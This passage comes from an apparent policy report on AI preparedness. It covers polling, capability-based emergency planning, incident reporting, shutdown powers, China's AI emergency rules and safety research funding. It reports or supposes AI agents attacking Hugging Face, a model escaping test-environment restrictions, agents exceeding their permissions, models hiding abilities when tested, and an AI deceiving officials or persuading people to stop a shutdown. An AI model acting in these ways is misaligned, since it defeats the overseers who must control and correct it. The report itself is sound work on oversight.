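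*Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules in April, even when the question said this might give China the lead in AI. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully, but it found little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

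### Why few people treat it as a priority

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, 5 or 6 per cent named AI as a top issue. The figures are rounded, but believing extinction likely seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters named AI as a top issue.

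People who call extinction likely may still care about it even if they don't choose AI as a top issue, since that choice means leaving out rent or health care. Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and compares AI with abortion. Polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. If he is right, the low priority voters give AI today is a poor guide to how they would react after a disaster, when a government might face sudden demands for policies that nobody had prepared.

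The reaction to data centres supports his explanation. People can see and hear them, and they became an important issue in major races before the November midterms. Superintelligence is more abstract, and people have done much less to oppose it. Roughly 71,000 people had signed the petition for a prohibition by late July. Even if all of them were American voters, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of the voters who oppose building superintelligence, going by the Bryson Gillette figure. Most of the others have probably never heard of the petition.

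### What popular accounts reach and change

The most successful online version of the warning is *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025), a YouTube video that retells the *AI 2027* scenario. Its makers work for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and wants more people to work on AI risk. They expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Chana Messinger, 2025) reports that it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing by December 2025, and 80,000 Hours later announced that it had passed 10 million views. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes. The video cost 11 cents per hour of viewing, including staff time. In 2026 a documentary, *The AI Doc*, brought the subject to cinemas.

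Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether either one changed people's minds, or for how long. Pew's figures are at most a hint. Concern among all American adults rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, the year the video reached most of its audience. It rose by eight points among adults under 30, who watch a lot of YouTube, but they also became much more worried about jobs.

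Experiments with shorter messages suggest that some effect is plausible. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk made readers slightly more inclined to believe in an AI catastrophe, though the researchers measured this immediately afterwards. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive account of AI's environmental effects, which made them more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. A message can therefore change what people say about policy, but half an hour of drama about superintelligence could have a quite different effect from a short text about energy.

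Fatalism is a reasonable worry too. A viewer who concludes that everyone will be dead by 2030 might join a campaign or give up, and soon after the video's release at least one viewer complained that it left people feeling helpless. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then the attack on Hugging Face, then possible catastrophes, and finishing with specific rules such as a compulsory "kill switch", which at least gives people something to ask for. But message tests measure how people react to an argument, and few of those who like it will write to a legislator.

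Older films such as "The Terminator" may shape public ideas about AI less than some critics fear. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

### What 386 experts asked for

Even a well-informed public could do little by itself. In 2026 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 386 technology experts around the world how people could become more resilient as AI spreads. Most wanted to change institutions before asking individuals to cope better. They were not a representative sample of experts, so the results describe only those who answered.

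Of those, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and 45 per cent thought people would have little or no resilience to change on that scale. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) also quotes an essay by Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy. He argues that individuals can't realistically find the errors and biases in complex systems alone, and need help from courts, regulators and professional standards. A patient whose insurer's AI has refused a claim needs someone with the power to reverse the decision much more than training in how neural networks work.

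The experts were mostly discussing AI's growing role in ordinary life, but the case for putting institutions first is even stronger for superintelligence, which personal resilience would not help anyone control. But people do not trust the institutions. In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Part of this distrust is partisan. Between 2024 and 2026, as a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans would most like international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how advanced AI develops, with the companies fourth.

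### What better understanding would take

Officials and scientists could start by being open about what they do not know. They often fear losing trust if they do, but experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues at Cambridge, published in 2020, found that giving a numerical range with a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. Specific warnings may also work better for AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* reports that people disliked general notices that AI can make mistakes and responded better to advice on how to check its answers. A minister could say that forecasts of superintelligence run from a few years to many decades, and explain which preparations make sense across that range. Claiming certainty in either direction is riskier, because a wrong date can discredit later warnings.

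The case for AI education is obvious, since most regular users of chatbots do not know how they produce an answer. Finland began offering a free online course, *Elements of AI*, in 2018, hoping to reach 1 per cent of its population, and more than a million people worldwide have since signed up. This is evidence of demand, but not that graduates are harder to deceive. A course about AI also goes out of date quickly. Lessons on habits, such as ringing a relative back on a known number after a suspicious call, should last longer than lessons on how the latest model works.

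Citizens' assemblies suit a different problem, deciding how much risk to accept. Organisers choose a cross-section of the public by lottery, give them time with experts who disagree, and ask for recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to remove it from the constitution. This is good evidence that ordinary people can work through a bitter dispute, although the vote might have gone the same way without the assembly. An assembly on AI could consider what to do if experts cannot agree that safety standards would work, a choice that the AI Policy Institute's poll made too easy. However, an assembly informs its members far more than it informs everyone else, and Ireland took about a year and a half to go from the first meeting to the referendum.

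Emergency exercises teach people how to act rather than what to think. In the Japanese city of Kamaishi, schools had practised running to high ground, and almost all of their nearly 3,000 pupils survived the 2011 tsunami. The closest equivalent for AI would be a drill for a large cyberattack, in which a town spends a day without card payments or online medical records to find out who cannot manage. Such drills would also help people prepare for ordinary power cuts. They would help less with a loss of control over AI, because families would have nowhere safe to go.

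#### Whether the public needs to understand at all

Few airline passengers can explain how air traffic control works, yet flying is very safe. Specialists usually manage specialist hazards, and a country might do better to spend its money on training more people to test AI models than on teaching everyone about AI. This is a strong objection to relying on public education to prevent loss of control, since a knowledgeable public will not stop an escaped model.

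The comparison with aviation is weaker where the public is part of the defence. Phishing works by fooling ordinary employees, and a group that used AI to seize power would have to get past voters, jurors and soldiers. Covid infections were also lower in countries where people trusted each other more. Aviation already has well-funded inspectors who can ground an aircraft, whereas the American centre that tests AI has little money and no power to block a release. Voters can change that, though they are unlikely to while so few rank AI among their top issues.

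They would not need much technical knowledge to do it. In the 1970s many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, before the government banned most of these cans in 1978. Few of them could have described the chemistry of the ozone layer. They had heard that the cans might do serious harm, and they could buy a roll-on deodorant instead.

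## What preparedness would require in regulation and research

Officials usually decide what to prepare for by ranking dangers by likelihood and severity, then planning for those at the top. That works badly for AI because forecasters disagree so much, and it failed for Covid when British officials planned for the wrong disease. Mengesha and colleagues recommend capability-based planning, a method already common in defence and homeland security. Planners identify abilities that would be useful in many different disasters instead of trying to guess which one will come.

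### Planning for many futures at once

The first step is to collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. Mengesha and colleagues took four dangers (loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-aided biological and cyber attacks) and divided each by three either-or questions, giving eight combinations per danger. For biological attacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether the people using the AI had authority to use it that way, and whether few or many people had access to it. Variety matters because any bias in the scenarios carries over into the plans. In the United States, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios from the 2000s involved terrorism, so the list of abilities officials drew from them leaned towards terrorism too.

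Planners then list what a government might have to do, pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". They rate each ability against each scenario:

- whether the scenario calls for it at all
- whether the response would fail without it
- how much it would help, from 1 to 3
- how much harm using it would do, from 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger).

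They also judge whether a competent government could improvise the ability in time.

The last step is to choose a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which an ability scores at least 2 for help and at most 2 for harm. A "worst-case" rule ignores harm and counts only the highest-severity scenarios in which the ability scores at least 2 for help and has no substitute.

The two rules can favour different abilities, as in this invented example. The number after each scenario is its severity, from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (a permanent disaster for humanity).

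| Scenario | Put one agency in charge | Shut down large data centres | Make vaccines quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped model spreads across rented computers (3) | Help 2, harm 1 | Help 3, harm 3, no substitute | Not needed |
| Terrorists release an AI-designed virus (2) | Help 2, harm 1 | Not needed | Help 3, harm 1, no substitute |
| Hackers use AI to disable hospitals (1) | Help 2, harm 1 | Help 1, harm 3 | Not needed |
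| A small group uses AI to seize power for good (3) | Help 1, harm 3 | Help 2, harm 3 | Not needed |
| **Passes under no-regret** | **3** | **0** | **1** |
| **Passes under worst-case** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

The no-regret rule favours putting one agency in charge, which fails only in the last scenario, where the group might take over the agency as well. The worst-case rule favours being able to shut down data centres, because nothing else would stop the escaped model. A government with little money could set up the agency now and work to make a shutdown less harmful. If hospitals and banks could run offline for a week, the harm from a shutdown might fall from 3 to 2, and the shutdown would then pass the no-regret rule against the escaped model too.

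In the real pilot, most rules gave nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came top under almost all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities likely to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions is nearly always useful but seldom stops a crisis by itself, and it passed in just 4 per cent of scenarios under that rule. Containing a model's deployment passed in 32 per cent, more than any other ability.

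The pilot also compared the abilities needed in its scenarios with those a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but only 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because most governments already have public health agencies and computer emergency teams, while hardly any have a team for regaining control of escaped AI models.

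These percentages are only illustrative, because they cover 13 of the 65 abilities on the list, each rated at most twice, and the researchers did the rating themselves. Completing the table with several raters would take thousands of expert judgements. The researchers also assumed a competent government acting in good faith, which is a poor assumption when the risk is concentration of power, because the government may be the danger. They deliberately did not address when to use each ability.

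Two of their recommendations need little money or further research. A government can choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and it can check whether it could reach its contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators in an emergency.

### Reporting trouble before it does harm

American state laws mostly require companies to report AI incidents only after death, injury or enormous damage. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failed safeguard. Companies would also report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, even if nobody got hurt. A regulator could revise the list of what must be reported, so that companies could stop reporting problems that were already well understood.

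Reporting an incident takes up staff time, possibly while those staff are trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full report once the danger has passed. The EU's code of practice for AI developers already sets different deadlines for different harms. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, companies have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

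The more serious danger is that companies will test less so that they have less to report. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set a minimum standard for testing and let companies submit some findings anonymously, pooled with other companies' findings. Anonymity would make it harder for a regulator to know which company to inspect. But voluntary reporting is no better for careful companies, because those that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny.

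Reports can also help attackers or competitors if they leak. They still need to be shared beyond a state office, because the officials who could act on them may work for the federal government or an ally. Arnold and Llerena note that EU law already allows the Commission to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

### Seeing inside the companies

A company's most capable model is often one it has not released. Covino and colleagues want the US government's voluntary testing framework to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally. They also want a common format for reporting whether such a model, or a disloyal employee using it, has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. They suggest that, in the meantime, Congress ask each company how often its internal agents exceeded their permissions in the past year, and how many of those cases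 anyone outside the company heard about. Those are good questions because the answers are numbers, and a company that can't supply them probably isn't monitoring its agents well.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that this is feasible, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Evaluators who need a company's permission may be unable to publish much of what they see.

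A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, but every extra person with access is another possible source of leaks. Hardware that lets a company prove it has kept a promise without revealing its secrets might help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes such hardware among its research priorities.

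Audits are only as good as the tests available to the auditor, and Casper and Mindermann describe AI auditing as still immature. A clean report could falsely reassure officials. An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge companies for the audits.

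### Emergency plans and the power to shut systems down

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides serious losses of control into adversarial ones, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it, and accidental ones, in which no AI does. In an accidental one, for instance, thousands of agents might react to each other faster than people can follow and use up the money or electricity that others depend on.

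For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which automatically interrupt activity when it crosses a limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. OpenAI's monitors, which pause work when a research model reaches the internet, are a small example. Companies and governments could install many more now without great expense. However, circuit-breakers can go off by mistake, and an attacker might set one off to take an important service offline.

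Officials responding to an adversarial AI would escalate in stages, with somebody authorising each one. They might begin by isolating particular machines, then cut networks and computing power, and close power stations and factories as a last resort. They would have to remove the AI before turning anything back on, because copies could lie dormant on ordinary devices and spread again if the network were restored too soon. Plans therefore need to cover removal and recovery as well as shutdown.

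The final stage could interrupt food supplies and kill patients who rely on powered equipment. Gruetzemacher would accept even catastrophic damage to prevent extinction. That position is defensible if officials know what they are facing, but they would have little time to find out, and the AI might be deceiving them. A more appealing proposal is to prepare society to survive a shutdown, with secure food and medicine supplies and backup power. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that most people could live through it. These preparations would also help after a storm or an ordinary power failure.

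Gruetzemacher thinks some precautions could work even against a superintelligence, because no AI, however intelligent, can hack a physical switch that only a person can operate. An AI might still persuade the person to flip the switch or leave it alone, but persuasion would be less reliable than hacking and more likely to be noticed.

A government facing protests or an election it might lose might also be tempted to use a power to cut networks, and many governments have shut down the internet for such reasons. A law could name the equipment that officials may switch off, make orders expire within days unless a court or parliament renews them, and require the government to publish its reasons afterwards. If a model was spreading by the minute, officials could not wait for a judge before issuing the first order, so much of the protection against misuse would have to come from quick review afterwards.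 Better security beforehand would reduce the need for these powers. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend protecting model weights and the techniques behind them.

### How China plans for AI emergencies

China has already made AI part of its national emergency system. In February 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: preparing for and trying to prevent disasters, watching for early signs of them, rescuing people, and rebuilding.

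In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 published guidelines that apply these phases to companies offering AI services. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor what goes into and comes out of their models, and notify regulators of significant incidents. Incidents are classed by four levels of severity, and the example given for the highest is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) points out that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control.

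Chinese officials discuss loss of control in other documents. In a 2024 governance framework, they warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and in the 2025 version they added that its intelligence could leap suddenly. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), regulators issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, requiring developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has therefore described the danger and its most detailed emergency procedure in different documents, much as Britain has separated its AI scenarios from its emergency planning.

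Zhang and colleagues propose to connect them through the registration that public AI services in China already need. To register a model, a developer must submit documents and show that the model avoids 31 kinds of risk, mostly concerning content, discrimination, and commercial or personal rights. Regulators could add a safety framework to the documents and dangerous abilities to the tests. This would be a fairly small legal change, but it would do little about models that companies use only internally. Chinese companies would also have to become more open. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

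Chinese regulators can act quickly when a problem is visible. Early in 2026, technology companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, and warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary failures, but OpenClaw wasn't trying to conceal its behavior, so the case doesn't show whether regulators could respond as quickly to a system that was.

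Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Mengesha and colleagues would object that this reasoning leaves governments unprepared for unfamiliar dangers. A government that counts misinformation among its gravest AI emergencies could also use emergency powers against its critics.

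### Coordinating with rivals

An escaped model could rent computers in almost any country, so even a good national plan may depend on foreign officials responding to requests for help. American and Chinese experts have begun to discuss this unofficially. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China to talk about loss of control shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in May. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, but making them is much easier than committing to let in inspectors.

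The distrust is obvious on both sides. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that leading American models could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference has proposed UN-centred arrangements for testing, early warning and emergency response, but the Trump administration rejects giving international bodies central control of AI.

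However, both countries have the same practical problem. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Hugging Face's defenders had used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the agents' attack.

Casper and Mindermann compare AI safety with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. Covino and colleagues propose a common format for alerts and an exchange through which AI and cloud companies could detect and disrupt attacking agents. But a detailed warning may teach a rival how to build a better model or carry out a better attack. Countries could begin by sharing that a model has escaped and how to recognise its activity, which reveals much less than explaining how it got out.

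### How much goes into safety research

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly from a small base. The philanthropic funders covered in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of these figures are guesses, and the totals count a little of the money twice. More than half of the 2026 total would come from one funder, Coefficient Giving, so the field's priorities depend heavily on its opinions.

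Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At that rate, a year's philanthropic funding would pay the company's bill for less than three weeks. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research because the bill also covers serving customers.

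Anthropic's own estimate allows a fairer comparison. The company estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is a small sample, and the company decided what to count as safety.

By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, and about 600 of them did technical research. There is no good comparable count of people working to make AI more capable, partly because many people do both. MIRI's plan for a research ban would involve checking on thousands or tens of thousands of skilled people, which gives a rough idea of the difference in size.

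Public grants for alignment research can be very small. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects in a British-led alignment programme will each receive up to $165,000 a year. The median OpenAI researcher uses AI worth about that much, at list prices, in a few months.

#### Where more computing power could come from

Covino and colleagues suggest requiring companies to set aside a minimum amount of computing power for defensive research. The AI Futures Project has a similar proposal for safety research that outsiders can examine. Under either proposal, companies would have to divert computing power from other uses or acquire more.

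Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the choice between taking computing power for safety research from customers and taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new abilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. If customers would gain a great deal from reaching the end of the rapid-progress period, giving them less computing power in the meantime loses less than slowing capability research. If they would gain little, slowing capability research loses less.

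In Gan's main example, a company takes computing power from customers and spends heavily on safety early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. Accumulated hazard, *H*, roughly halves in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, where the probability of catastrophe is *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*). The halving depends on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured well. The model is more useful for comparing sources of computing power than for predicting the risk.

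A legal minimum would also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count all of that training toward the minimum. Auditors would have to check such claims against a definition agreed beforehand.

More research would not have prevented every recent failure. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many AI incidents. OpenAI, for example, already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

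### Which results would help most

Reliable tests for dangerous abilities probably come first. A company's safety threshold, an auditor's report and a government's decision to block a model are all of little use if the model can hide what it can do. Casper and Mindermann want tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, as well as studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers. To check such tests, one team could train a model with a secret ability or aim and another could try to find it. Repeated failure would be a clear warning that the tests are unreliable, though success would not prove that they could catch a cleverer model.

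Alignment methods that keep working on stronger systems would be even more valuable, but it is harder to know when anyone has found one. Developers now use AI to supervise other AI, so Casper and Mindermann call for ways to check that the supervisor is trustworthy. They also want models' written reasoning to stay honest and readable. MIRI's researchers would reply that none of this settles how a system will behave once it can take over. Before systems reach that point, researchers could publish predictions of how the next, more capable model will behave under their methods, then check them. Several correct predictions in a row would be decent evidence of progress, while repeated misses would strengthen the case for slowing down.

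Defensive tools are the safest investment because they also help against human attackers. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Finding flaws is therefore no longer the main difficulty. The outages of November 2026 suggest that hospitals and banks need tools to check whether a repair will break something before they install it. For biological attacks, the obvious equivalent is worldwide screening of DNA orders.

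Open-weight models need different protections because users can remove many of their safeguards. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. They say that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. But a model that has learned little about dangerous viruses is also less useful for developing vaccines.

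### What the four views could agree on

People who disagree about superintelligence could still support many of the same measures. Nobody has asked all four camps about a common list of measures, so some of what follows is inferred from the work of their best-known writers.

| Measure | Who could accept it | Main sticking point |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious failures, including internal ones | All four | Which failures count |
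| Independent audits with legal backing | All four | Supporters of a ban think audits are far from enough |
| Better defences for hospitals and power grids | All four | Who pays |
| A lead agency and regular emergency drills | All four | What powers the agency gets |
| Government power to block dangerous models | Supporters of a ban, and many who think institutions can catch up | People who expect slow diffusion oppose approval for every release |
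| A worldwide ban on building superintelligence | Supporters of a ban | The others doubt that it is necessary or possible |
| Wider access to open models as a defence | People who expect slow diffusion | It makes a later halt much harder |
| Starting the intelligence explosion sooner, to spread it out | Some who think institutions can catch up | It leaves less time before the danger begins |
| A ban on the bulk sale of personal data | Mainly critics concerned with present harms | It does little about loss of control |

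The measures everyone could accept are mostly meant to find out what is happening and limit the damage, while the disputed ones decide who may build what. A government could start on the first group without settling the argument about superintelligence, though supporters of a ban would warn that it might then think it had done enough.

Groups that agree in principle on a reporting law could also disagree about what it should cover. MIRI's researchers would want it to cover a model that hid its reasoning, while Bender and Hanna would want it to cover a wrongful arrest like Robert Williams's. California's law does not clearly cover OpenAI's escaped agents and was not written for cases like Williams's. A broader law could cover both, but probably through separate offices, because the people best able to judge a failed test environment should not be the ones reviewing police evidence.
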